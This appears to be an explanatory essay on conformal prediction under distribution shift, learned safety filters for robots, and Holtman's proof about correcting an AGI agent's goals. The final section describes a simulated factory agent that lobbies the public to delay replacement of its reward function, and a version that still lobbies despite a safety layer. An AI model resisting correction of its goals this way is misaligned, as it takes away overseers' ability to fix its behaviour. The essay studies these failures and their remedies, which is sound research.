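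But the company doesn't know which world it is in. If it has data on 1,000 trips, the chance that the strange trip appears among them is at most one in a million. The method receives the same data in both worlds almost every time, so it has to give nearly the same intervals. In the real world, its interval at x must therefore contain a million kWh at least 89.9999% of the time. Making the strange trip even rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like, and the same argument works for any other outcome. Lee and Barber's result about unbounded costs, described earlier, relies on a similar event that almost never appears in the data.

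The theorem also rules out a method that gives sensible intervals when the data are well behaved and very wide ones only for unusual distributions, because it applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including the smoothest. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same limit differently, by treating the choice of a prediction set as a hypothesis-testing problem.

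A weaker demand is coverage for every group that makes up at least some share δ of the population. Barber and colleagues show that this is possible but hardly useful. The company can get 90% coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of its trips by building 99% intervals for everyone. Those intervals miss at most 1% of all trips, so even if every miss fell in one such group, at most a tenth of that group would be missed. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this kind of trivial solution, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of trips that have nothing in common. They suggest limiting the demand to groups of similar cases, such as patients close to one another in age and symptoms, which makes narrower intervals possible.

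### Limits on how uneven the errors can be

Since the impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee for every input, researchers have recently studied how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) starts from a consequence of the ordinary guarantee. If the miss rate averages 10% over all trips, then by Markov's inequality at most 20% of trips can have a miss rate of 50% or more, and at most 10% can have a miss rate of 100%. The highway and city example reaches the second limit exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without further information.

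Knowing the variance of the miss rate across trips would allow a tighter bound. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, Cantelli's inequality, which extends Markov's by using the variance, lowers the maximum possible share of trips with a miss rate of 50% or more from 20% to about 6%. However, the company has to estimate the variance from data, and the paper's theorem for real data assumes that the estimator's error stays within a known limit.

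Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, avoid this extra assumption by aiming for a different guarantee. They treat the miss rate as a function of the input and limit the norm of that function, mainly the L² norm, which is the square root of the average squared miss rate. If every trip has a 10% miss rate, the norm is 10%. If the 90% of trips on highways have a miss rate of zero and the 10% in the city have a miss rate of 100%, the average is still 10%, but the norm is √0.1, or about 32%. Limiting the norm therefore limits how much the errors can be concentrated on a few inputs. With a norm of at most 10%, no more than 4% of inputs can have a miss rate of 50% or more.

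Lee and Ren's procedure achieves such a limit exactly, with a finite sample and for any distribution. This is possible because it controls a relaxed miss rate, such as the average over a neighbourhood of each input, instead of the rate at the input itself. The invisible trip in the impossibility proof affects a single point, so averaging over a neighbourhood makes its effect negligible. In their tests, the procedure's intervals were about as wide as those from ordinary conformal prediction when the ordinary intervals already had even coverage. The guarantee still allows very poor coverage in a small neighbourhood, and it requires i.i.d. data.

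To guarantee coverage at one exact input, an analyst has to assume something about how outcomes behave at nearby inputs. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a coverage bound of this kind under local regularity conditions, which exclude abrupt changes like the invisible trip. Many methods estimate the right threshold for each input. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), they either fit a model of the quantiles or give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Coverage for a particular trip depends on the quality of that estimate, although the marginal guarantee can still hold when the estimate is bad.

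### Electricity in Australia, 1996 to 1999

All of this assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) measures what happens when it doesn't. The paper uses two and a half years of electricity prices and demand in two Australian states, New South Wales and Victoria, to predict how much electricity would flow between them. To remove the daily cycle, it keeps only the 3,444 readings from 9 a.m. to noon. At each reading, it builds a 90% interval from the readings before it.

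They compared ordinary conformal prediction with a version that gives recent readings more weight. Each reading counts for 99% as much as the one after it, so the latest 100 readings carry about 63% of the total weight in a long record. A third version also gives recent readings more weight when fitting the model. As a control, they repeated the comparison with the readings in random order, which makes the data exchangeable.

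| Method | Coverage, true order | Average width, true order | Coverage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Recent errors weighted | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Recent errors and model weighted | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

In the control, the same numbers gave almost exactly 90% coverage when shuffled, so the order of the data caused the loss. Coverage averaged 85.2%, but it was far below the target for a long period in the middle. The flow between the states had become noisier, so the errors from calmer months gave intervals that were too narrow. Coverage recovered when the flow settled down. The third method did best because a model fitted mainly to recent data made smaller errors. Its intervals were both narrower and more reliable than the ordinary ones.

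Coverage can fall further when the new cases come from a different place. In a second experiment, the researchers used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote had changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other American counties, as a forecaster might on election night. Ordinary conformal prediction covered only 74.3% of those other counties.

### A bound on the lost coverage

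Barber and colleagues also proved a bound on how much coverage the method can lose, which holds for any data at all:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w × d.

The sum runs over the calibration cases. For each case, w is its share of the total weight, and d measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if that case and the new case swapped places. d is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so every d is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary guarantee.

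When cases are independent, d is at most twice the distance between the distribution of the old case and that of the new one. If conditions drift slowly, so that this distance grows by 1 in 10,000 with each reading, the loss of coverage with the 99% weights is at most 2 percentage points. Just after a sudden change, when a safety system would most need its intervals to be right, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The loss could still be up to 37 points after 100 readings, and the bound falls below 5 points only after about 300.

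The bound can also be loose. When the share of the vans' trips that are in the city rises from 10% to 50%, the distance between an old trip and a new one is 0.4. The bound for independent data then allows a loss of 79 points, but the actual loss is 40.

A more serious difficulty is that the company cannot calculate d, because it depends on the distribution of a case that has not happened yet. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "meaningless" if the bound is very large, and that anyone who relies on the result is implicitly assuming the bound is small. They argue that rough knowledge is often enough. An engineer who expects gradual drift can give more weight to recent data without knowing how fast the drift will be, and if no drift occurs, the weights do not reduce coverage. But they say that if the new case is nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without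 further assumptions.

### Reweighting for a known shift

An engineer who knows exactly how the inputs will change can restore the full guarantee by weighting the calibration scores with likelihood ratios, the importance weights described earlier.

For the vans, highway trips fall from 90% to 50% of the total, a ratio of 0.56, and city trips rise from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5. Suppose the calibration set has 90 highway trips and 9 city trips, and the new trip is in the city. The calibration weights add up to 90 × 0.56 + 9 × 5 = 95, and the new trip's weight of 5 brings the total to 100. The new trip's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. The threshold is the score at which the weights, added in order from the lowest score to the highest, reach 90% of the total. The highway trips supply 50% and each city trip 5%, so the threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine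 city scores. If the new trip is on a highway, the total is slightly smaller but the threshold is the same.

A new city score is equally likely to have any of ten ranks among the city scores, so it falls within this threshold 80% of the time. The intervals cover every highway trip, and half the trips are now in the city, so overall coverage is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%.

The guarantee is again an average, and coverage is still lower for city trips than for highway trips. A separate threshold for each group would have given both 90% coverage without the company having to know the new mix.

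Weighting is more useful when there are no obvious groups, but it has the same limits here as in the office building. It fails if the batteries have aged and the model has no record of their age, or if the vans start using mountain roads that no calibration trip covered. The theorem also requires the true ratio, although an estimate may be good enough in practice.

### A guarantee for any distribution that someone can write down

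The title of Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, seems to promise a way around these conditions. The theorem behind it is correct, and it extends the counting argument. Suppose two calibration trips and one new trip have scores of 1, 2 and 5, but nobody knows which score belongs to which trip. If the trips are exchangeable, the new trip has the score of 5 with probability 1/3. If errors tend to grow as the batteries age, the new trip is more likely to have it. With the joint probability density f of the whole sequence, one can calculate exactly how likely:

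probability that value i came last = (sum of f over the orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Prinster and colleagues weight the scores by these probabilities and prove that the resulting set has coverage of at least 1 − α. Exchangeability is the special case in which all orderings are equally likely, so f cancels and the weights are equal.

The method needs f, which describes the calibration cases and the new one jointly, including how each depends on those before it. Prinster and colleagues concede that people often do not know f, and write that "the primary motivation of distribution-free [uncertainty quantification] is that very deficiency". They also call the most general case "exceedingly impractical to compute". That case requires a calculation over every ordering of the trips. Three trips have 6 orderings, but 100 trips have about 10¹⁵⁸.

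So for every distribution there is a conformal method that is valid for it, but this is weaker than having one method that is valid for every distribution. A company that used the wrong f would get the wrong weights and have no guarantee. If it knew f completely, it would hardly need conformal prediction, because it could calculate the distribution of the next trip's charge directly from that trip's conditions and everything that had happened before.

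The theorem is more useful when part of f is known and the rest cancels. Prinster and colleagues apply it to programs that choose their own data. In one simulated task, a program starts with 32 measured proteins, fits a model, and picks the next protein at random, favouring those with a high predicted fitness. Its choices shift the distribution at every step, but the selection probabilities are known because the program sets them. The unknown part is how a protein's fitness depends on its sequence. That relationship doesn't change from step to step, so it appears equally in every ordering and cancels out of the formula.

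After five steps the calculation still involves about 52 million terms, compared with about 10⁴³ for a general f, and the researchers shortened it further by including only the most recent steps. This approximation kept coverage above the target for all five steps, while ordinary conformal prediction and an earlier correction both fell below it. With a neural network as the model, some intervals were infinitely wide because the program had moved too far from its original data for a finite interval to be safe. The researchers had to restrict the program to more cautious choices to get finite intervals.

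This helps a robot or research agent that causes the shift itself and records the probabilities behind its choices. It doesn't help when the weather, the users or an adversary causes the shift, because nobody has a record of the probabilities behind it.

### Hullman's criticism and the case for the method

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use uncertainty, objects in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) that some medical papers present such repairs as if coverage could survive a shift without any new assumptions. In her view, there is no "knowledge-free" way around a violated assumption. Even the approach by Gibbs and colleagues, which seems to her to assume the least, requires the analyst to choose a class of functions describing the shifts to guard against. The guarantee doesn't apply to shifts outside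 that class.

She finds similar overstatement in a *Nature Medicine* commentary, which said that conformal prediction could produce "personalized measures of uncertainty" for each patient. That is the distribution-free conditional coverage that the impossibility theorem rules out. She also finds it in papers that describe the score as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect a shift. The score compares a case with what the model has learned, so a model that is confidently wrong about a new kind of patient may give the wrong diagnosis an ordinary score.

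Hullman also criticises papers that dismiss all conformal prediction because its simplest version gives only marginal coverage, when other versions give coverage for each group or under stated kinds of shift. In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), she describes herself as more open-minded about the method than Recht. She argues that any number for uncertainty leaves something out, but that a forecast with one is often still better than a forecast alone.

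Cherian defends the guarantee as "about as clean of a result as you'll see in statistics", with a single assumption about where the new case comes from. Most alternatives need that assumption and more. A conventional interval may also assume that errors follow a bell curve or that the model has the right form, and it can fail if any of these assumptions is wrong, even when the distribution hasn't shifted. The 2022 bound also supports the method, since it shows that a small departure from exchangeability causes only a small loss of coverage. This may explain why the method often works on data that are not quite exchangeable. One reader of Hullman's blog, who models health insurance claims, expected Covid to ruin the coverage of conformal intervals but reported that it hadn't. That is only an anecdote, and the same method lost far more coverage in the election experiment.

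Hullman's point about knowledge seems right, but the repairs can still be useful because companies often know something about a coming shift. The van company can use its order book to estimate how the downtown contract it has signed will change its mix of trips, though it can't know which streets a burst water main will close next month. For changes that nobody can describe in advance, engineers can use adaptive conformal inference, which widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success.

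## A robot safety filter that adapts when its world model is wrong

Adaptive conformal inference resizes prediction sets while a system runs, and it keeps the long-run share of outcomes that fall outside them near a chosen target for any sequence of events. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, used it to make a robot more cautious when observations contradict its world model. Their filter prevented many failures in tests, but its guarantee needs an assumption that adaptive conformal inference alone does not.

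### How a safety filter uses a world model

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot's task policy proposes before the motors carry it out. If the action looks dangerous, a backup policy takes over. Traditional filters rely on equations of motion, which are hard to write for a vase seen through a camera, so researchers have begun to build filters on world models learned from recordings.

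In these models, an encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. Engineers also train a classifier l(z), which is negative when something has gone wrong, such as a vase lying on its side. The filter then needs a safety value V(z), the lowest l that the robot will encounter if it behaves as safely as possible from now on:

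V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and the highest V(z′) that any action can reach.

Here z′ is the next latent state according to the dynamics model. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter therefore lets the ordinary policy act only when V at the predicted next state is above a small threshold.

The filter inherits the model's errors in two ways. Engineers train V on sequences of states the model generates, and at run time the filter applies V to a state the model predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training data included no drives into one of these areas. When the model generated a drive into that area, the car jumped to a safe spot a moment later. A value function learned from such sequences will rate driving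 into that area as safe.

### Predictors that agree and are wrong

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, trains several predictors of the next latent state from different random starting points and measures how much their predictions disagree. The predictions tend to differ more where training data are scarcer. UNISafe treats any state with high disagreement as a failure to avoid. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, the arm failed in 20% of 1,000 runs with UNISafe, 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and 41% with no filter.

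However, all the predictors learn from the same recordings. If those recordings contain only dry floors, their predictions will also agree on a wet floor. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even where disagreement is low.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a further problem in the type of world model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of learning systems. They trained five predictors for each model and generated 50-step sequences from unfamiliar starting states. The predictors disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement quickly fell to its normal level while the gap between the predicted and true positions of the simulated body kept growing. The sequences had drifted towards situations common in training, where the predictors agree. A filter that relies on disagreement may therefore intervene less as its predictions get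 worse. The model also overestimated the rewards the robot would earn.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces ACoFi, which compares the safety value predicted for an action with a value recalculated after the robot has acted. If the predictions were too optimistic, ACoFi raises the filter's threshold. Huriot and colleagues call the safety guarantee soft because it limits only an average error rate. Cao and Bansal object that both values come from a function learned inside the same world model. If that model has never included ice, the two values can match and both be wrong.

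Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. At every step, they calculate the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new images. They then use adaptive conformal inference to set a margin of error for the next prediction based on past errors.

### The update rule and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the rule. Before each step, the method sets a radius so that a share a of past errors lie outside it. It counts a miss if the next error is larger than the radius. Keeping a fixed at the target miss rate α would amount to ordinary split conformal prediction on past errors, which can fail when conditions change. The adaptive version changes a after every step:

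new a = a + λ × (α − err),

where err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. A miss then lowers a by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and a success raises a by 0.01, which shrinks it. These changes balance when there are four successes for every miss, a miss rate of 20%.

The proof relies on a convention for extreme values of a. If a falls to 0 or below, the radius becomes infinite, which rules out a miss at the next step, so a rises. If a reaches 1 or above, the prediction set is empty, which guarantees a miss at the next step, so a falls. Since each step changes a by less than λ, a always stays between −λ and 1 + λ.

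Now add up the changes over T steps, of which K were misses:

final a − initial a = λ × (αT − K).

Dividing by λT and rearranging gives

K/T − α = (initial a − final a) / (λT).

If a starts at α, the difference between its initial and final values is at most max(α, 1 − α) + λ. Therefore

|K/T − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT).

With Cao and Bansal's settings, the right-hand side is 0.85/5 = 0.17 after 100 steps, so the miss rate is between 3% and 37%. After 10,000 steps, the miss rate is within 0.17 percentage points of 20%.

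This derivation uses no probability distribution. It relies only on the facts that an infinite radius cannot miss, that an empty set must miss, and that the robot can find out after each step whether its prediction missed. The bound therefore holds even if an adversary chooses every error, as it did for the office robot's stopping clearance.

Gibbs and Candès also tested the rule on real data by predicting the volatility of share prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of fixed-level intervals fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of adaptive intervals stayed within chance variation of 90%.

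### What a long-run average leaves out

The bound limits how many misses occur, but they can all occur at the worst moment. Suppose a robot has made 60 accurate predictions, a is at 0.2, and the robot then drives onto ice, where its prediction errors jump to ten times their usual size and stay that large. The first four large errors are misses. By then a has fallen to 0.04, and the radius is large enough to cover errors of the new size. If the robot takes ten steps a second, the misses last 0.4 seconds. A longer run of accurate predictions before the ice would hardly change this, because five misses in a row always take a from 0.2 to 0 and make the radius infinite.

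The delay can be longer if a starts higher. Suppose the errors shrink for 80 steps without a miss, so that a climbs from 0.2 to 1. If the errors then grow at every step, 25 misses in a row can follow. Those misses are 24% of the 105 steps, which is well within the bound, even if the robot is beside the vase for the full 2.5 seconds they last.

A rule can also meet the target without learning anything. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that ignores the data and uses the largest possible radius on a share 1 − α of the steps and a radius of zero on the rest. With a 20% target, it could cover every outcome on four steps, miss on the fifth, and repeat this indefinitely. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar rule as a baseline for checking coverage figures and calls its sets "practically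 useless". Adaptive conformal inference is meant to do better, but its proof relies on the same two extremes. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that the bound can hold even if the method's sets contain everything or nothing on a substantial share of steps. Reports of good long-run coverage therefore need to include the size of the sets.

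The rule also changes a by the same amount after a near miss as after a catastrophe, which Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. A series of severe violations could therefore send a robot out of control before the rule adapts. In their version, when a prediction miss coincides with a safety violation, the rule lowers a by an extra amount proportional to the cost of the violation. This limits the average cost as well as the frequency of violations, but both limits are still averages over time.

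Tight control of the average can even make coverage at individual steps less accurate. Suppose the errors are i.i.d., and an ideal method that knows their distribution misses on each step with probability 20%. Over 10,000 steps, it will average 2,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 40. Adaptive conformal inference, with Cao and Bansal's settings, is guaranteed to stay within 17 of 2,000. It can do this only by making the radius wider than ideal after more misses than expected and narrower than ideal after fewer. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that a method can keep the long-run miss rate within about 1/√T of the target on every sequence and still match split conformal prediction's accuracy on i.i.d. data, up to a constant factor. Any bound that shrinks faster, such as the 1/T bound above, makes coverage at individual steps less accurate.

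### Why the radius needs a cap

Cao and Bansal use the radius to set how pessimistic the filter is. They search the states within that radius of the predicted next latent state for the one with the lowest safety value, which determines whether the filter intervenes. When the world model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. As the model's errors grow, the radius grows and the search covers more states. If it finds one in which the vase falls, the backup policy takes over.

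An infinite radius would always include a failure, so the backup policy would take over at once, even if the arm were nowhere near the vase. A large but finite radius includes lists of numbers that correspond to no physical situation. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius. But the proof of the long-run bound needs an infinite radius whenever a reaches 0. With a cap, an error can still fall outside the radius when that happens.

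They choose the cap from calibration runs to limit how often this happens. In their simulated arm experiment, they recorded 100 runs and found the error that the world model exceeded on 10% of the steps in each run. They set the cap at the 95% quantile of those 100 values, which was 2.0. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, there is at least a 95% probability that its errors exceed the cap on no more than 10% of its steps.

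An error outside the capped radius must exceed either the uncapped radius or the cap. The update rule keeps counting misses against the uncapped radius, so its bound still holds. Adding the two limits for a run of 100 steps gives

0.20 + 0.17 + 0.10 = 0.47.

So Cao and Bansal's theorem guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that errors exceed the radius on at most 47% of the steps. In longer runs, the 0.17 shrinks towards zero and the limit approaches 30%. The 47% limit is looser than necessary. Because a starts at 0.2 and cannot fall below −0.05, the update rule allows at most 25 misses in 100 steps, not 37, and the combined limit could be 35%.

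The cap requires exchangeability, which the method did not originally assume. The assumption applies only to whole runs, so consecutive steps within a run can still depend on one another. But it excludes the situations for which Cao and Bansal designed the filter. For example, a run on ice is not exchangeable with calibration runs on dry ground, so the theorem gives no limit for it.

Even when the theorem applies, it limits prediction errors and does not directly limit collisions. A large error may be harmless, for example if the model misjudges how a tomato bounces in a pan. A robot can also fail while every error stays within the radius if the safety value is wrong, the search misses the worst state, or the backup policy cannot prevent the failure.

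The encoder also limits what the filter can detect. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that if the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, no filter that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish them. Neither can a monitor that checks for prediction errors in those states. For instance, if the encoder discards information about a thin film of water on the floor, the filter will detect the water only when the robot starts to slide.

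### A slippery zone, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that steers around obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the drive they describe, the rival filters let the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the learned values suggested that the car was getting safer. UNISafe's predictors agreed until the collision, and a map of their disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and elsewhere. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, so the radius of Cao and Bansal's filter grew and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

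One drive shows how the signals differ, but not how often each filter fails. The layout also helped, because the car drove some distance on the slippery ground before reaching the obstacle. If the slippery ground had begun right beside the obstacle, the filter would have detected the error too late.

In a larger test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which were failures. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'.

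The researchers then deliberately made the world model wrong by halving or doubling the length of time each predicted step covered, or by giving the model images up to four steps old. Their filter now had the highest success rate, and far fewer failures than ACoFi or LatentSafe, a filter that does not adapt. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it left many runs unfinished. It classified so many states as unfamiliar that the backup policy kept interrupting, and the arm stalled.

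Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished than before. They defend this by arguing that failures are irreversible, while an unfinished run leaves the robot intact and able to continue. The argument is reasonable, but it favours UNISafe even more. Which filter is better depends on the consequences of a stall. An arm that freezes beside a vase does no damage, but the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco held up an ambulance.

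In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. A filter counted as rescuing a failure if it intervened in time to stop the tomato from landing outside the bin.

| Condition | Failures rescued |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | Many, with all four filters |
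| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe, few with LatentSafe and ACoFi |
| Images ten steps old | Twice as many with Cao and Bansal's filter as with the best rival |

UNISafe's predictors again agreed with each other when the images were old, even though the model was wrong. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, which was slower than the 17 or 18 the alternatives took but fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

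These results support the central claim that observed error can reveal a fault even when the predictors agree. But each count of rescues comes from only 20 replays, so a rate near one half would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The replays also followed fixed sequences of actions, so they could not reproduce the stalling that UNISafe had shown in simulation. The experimenters chose faults that make predictions and observations disagree, which is the signal their filter uses. A gripper that loosens a little every day might cause an accident without ever producing a large error in a single step.

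The formal guarantee for the hardware was weaker, too. The researchers had only 30 calibration runs and used 0.25 for both calibration settings. Over 100 steps, the theorem guarantees with at least 75% probability that errors exceed the radius on no more than 62% of the steps.

### A filter that changes its own data

Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors after they occur and provides no formal safety guarantee. They also warn that the filter can break exchangeability when it intervenes. The backup policy then pulls the arm back and moves it in ways the ordinary policy never would. If the calibration runs contain no such movements, the cap may be wrong for runs in which the filter intervenes.

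Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how far coverage can fall when only behaviour changes. They used the same 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and the same published world model throughout, but drew calibration cases that favoured small movements and test cases that favoured large ones, for which the model's errors were bigger. With the most extreme shift, prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 90% covered only 55% of the test cases. Importance weighting restored coverage to 91%, even with estimated weights, but it reduced the effective sample size of the calibration set from 500 to about 73.

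That repair worked because every test movement could also appear in the calibration data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a case where this condition doesn't hold. A delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but has no data on the forklifts that use it. Errors measured in the main corridor are little help in estimating the model's error on the shortcut, and the robot made those measurements out of date by choosing the new route.

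Collecting new calibration runs with the filter switched on would not solve the problem. Those runs would lead to a new cap, which would change when the filter intervenes, so the runs would again come from a different system than the one being deployed. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in the related case of a robot moving among people or vehicles that react to it. Its solution is to enlarge the prediction sets whenever the policy changes, in proportion to the size of the change. This requires a known limit on how strongly the people or vehicles react, which is a new assumption about the world.

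The update rule's bound still holds, because it is valid for any sequence, including one that the robot influences. But it applies only to the actions that the robot takes. Qiao and colleagues simulated a system that might choose one of its actions as rarely as once in 1,000 steps. Adaptive conformal inference met its 90% target on the actions taken, but its prediction sets would have covered only about 42% of the outcomes of the worst-covered action. A filter needs good predictions for such actions, because it must judge an action before allowing it.

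Qiao and colleagues correct the error by giving more weight to outcomes of rarely chosen actions, which works if the system tries every action with at least some known minimum probability. A recommendation system can meet this condition by occasionally showing users a random item, but a safety filter can't meet it without sometimes letting the robot knock over the vase.

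## Holtman's safety proof for all possible environments

Cao and Bansal's theorem covers only runs that resemble the calibration runs. Koen Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) proves two safety properties without calibration data. Holtman wanted owners to be able to correct the goals of a future agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) after switching it on. AGI is roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Both properties hold for any set of states the world could be in and any probabilities of moving between them. The proof can be this general because it covers only how the agent chooses its actions and leaves the computer that runs the agent out of the modeled world.

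### Paying the agent for a change of goal

The agent scores outcomes with a formula called a reward function, and chooses actions to maximise its total reward. The people who write the reward function will make mistakes, so they need to be able to replace it. But replacing it may lower the agent's total reward as measured by the old function, which gives the agent a reason to prevent the change.

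Holtman illustrates this with a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and spend what is left on lobbying the public. A petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car 1. After the sixth step the public, worried about global warming, uploads a new reward function that takes away 2 points for each petrol car. Lobbying delays the upload. Lobbying for a step earns the agent 2 points less than building 10 petrol cars. Each step of delay gains it 10 points, because ten petrol cars earn 20 under the old function and ten electric cars earn 10 under the new one. In the simulations, an ordinary agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and at the two highest levels of lobbying power the upload never happened.

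Holtman's safety layer uses two reward functions. Authorised people can replace the payload reward function through an input terminal. The container reward function is permanent. It pays whatever the current payload function pays, and when the payload function changes it adds a single balancing term:

balancing term = V(old) − V(new).

V(old) is the total reward the agent could expect from then on if it kept the old payload function for good, and V(new) is the corresponding total for the new one. In the factory, 19 steps remain after the upload. If later points count as much as earlier ones, V(old) is 19 × 20 = 380 and V(new) is 19 × 10 = 190. The agent therefore receives the difference, 190 points, at once and earns another 190 by building electric cars. Its total is 380 with or without the upload, so it would lose 2 points by lobbying and gain nothing. With the layer, the simulated agent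 never lobbied.

### Properties S1 and S2

Holtman divides each state of the world into three parts. The signal i is the payload function the terminal is sending now, p is the one it sent a step earlier, and x is everything else, including the people and the terminal as a physical object. The agent detects a change when i and p differ.

Under property S1, the agent always takes the same action as an agent whose reward function is permanently fixed as the current payload function. S1 requires condition C1, that p always equals the previous value of i.

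The proof works backwards from the agent's final step. Suppose the agent's expected total with n steps left is always V(p), the value of keeping the previous payload function. Now add one more step. The balancing term depends only on the present state, so it adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect the choice. By C1, the next p will be the present i, so whatever the agent does now, its expected total from the next step on is the value of keeping i. It therefore ranks its actions as an agent committed to i would. Adding the balancing term to its expected total gives V(p) again, so the argument repeats for any number of steps. To extend the proof to an unlimited future, Holtman assumes that later rewards count for less and that rewards don't grow too fast, which a fixed maximum and minimum reward would ensure.

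This argument works for all probabilities because no step depends on how likely any event is, but it does depend on C1. If a faulty terminal sometimes changes i and p at the same moment, the agent gets no compensation for the new payload function and has a reason to lobby again.

Property S2 is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. More exactly, if two worlds differ only in how likely each future upload is, the agent takes the same action in both. S2 requires C1 and a further condition, C2, which is that i and p affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If a screen showed an engine supplier the payload function directly from the agent's computer, it would violate C2, because the supplier could react to the signal before the agent acted. C2 still allows people to know what they typed into the terminal, because their knowledge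 is part of x.

### What "all environments" ranges over

For an agent that knows its world perfectly, "all environments" means every set of states and every set of transition probabilities that satisfy the conditions. Storms, for example, can be common or rare, and can come singly or in clusters. They can also become more frequent over the years, because a state may include the date. Like other guarantees without probabilities, this one covers every member of a stated set, which here is enormous. The guaranteed safe AI programme puts specifications over all possible worlds at the top of one of its scales. But this guarantee requires the agent to know the true probabilities and the exact present state, which no real agent does.

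Holtman therefore also designed a learning agent, which estimates the probabilities from its own observations and plans a limited number of steps ahead. It plans inside its learned model, which Holtman built so that C1 and C2 are true in it whatever the data. The model predicts the rest of the world without using i or p, and gives zero probability to any future in which p differs from the previous i. S2 therefore holds from the moment the agent starts running, before it has learned anything.

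The proof holds even if the real terminal violates both conditions. An agent with perfect knowledge would foresee that the faulty terminal would deny it compensation, and would lobby. The learning agent's model cannot represent that fault, so the agent doesn't plan around it. Holtman suspects that such a terminal might still make the agent slightly less safe in other ways, by causing more prediction errors.

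So C1 and C2 restrict the world for the ideal agent, but only the agent's own model for the learning agent. The learning agent's guarantee covers more environments because it is weaker. It is only that the agent's next action, given what it has learned, does not depend on who will control the terminal, and what it has learned may be badly wrong. Holtman contrasts this with a guarantee about the world, such as never breaking a vase, which an agent that is still learning cannot meet with perfect reliability.

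### What the two properties allow

Even with perfect knowledge, an agent can satisfy S1 and S2 and still behave badly. In a second version of the factory, people who see petrol cars still coming out after the upload decide the system is broken and disable the petrol machinery. Here the agent with the safety layer did lobby at medium levels of lobbying power, though not at low or high ones. Under S1, the agent plans as if its petrol goal were permanent, so it expects to keep building petrol cars after the upload and then lose its machinery. It lobbies to delay the upload because that would delay the loss.

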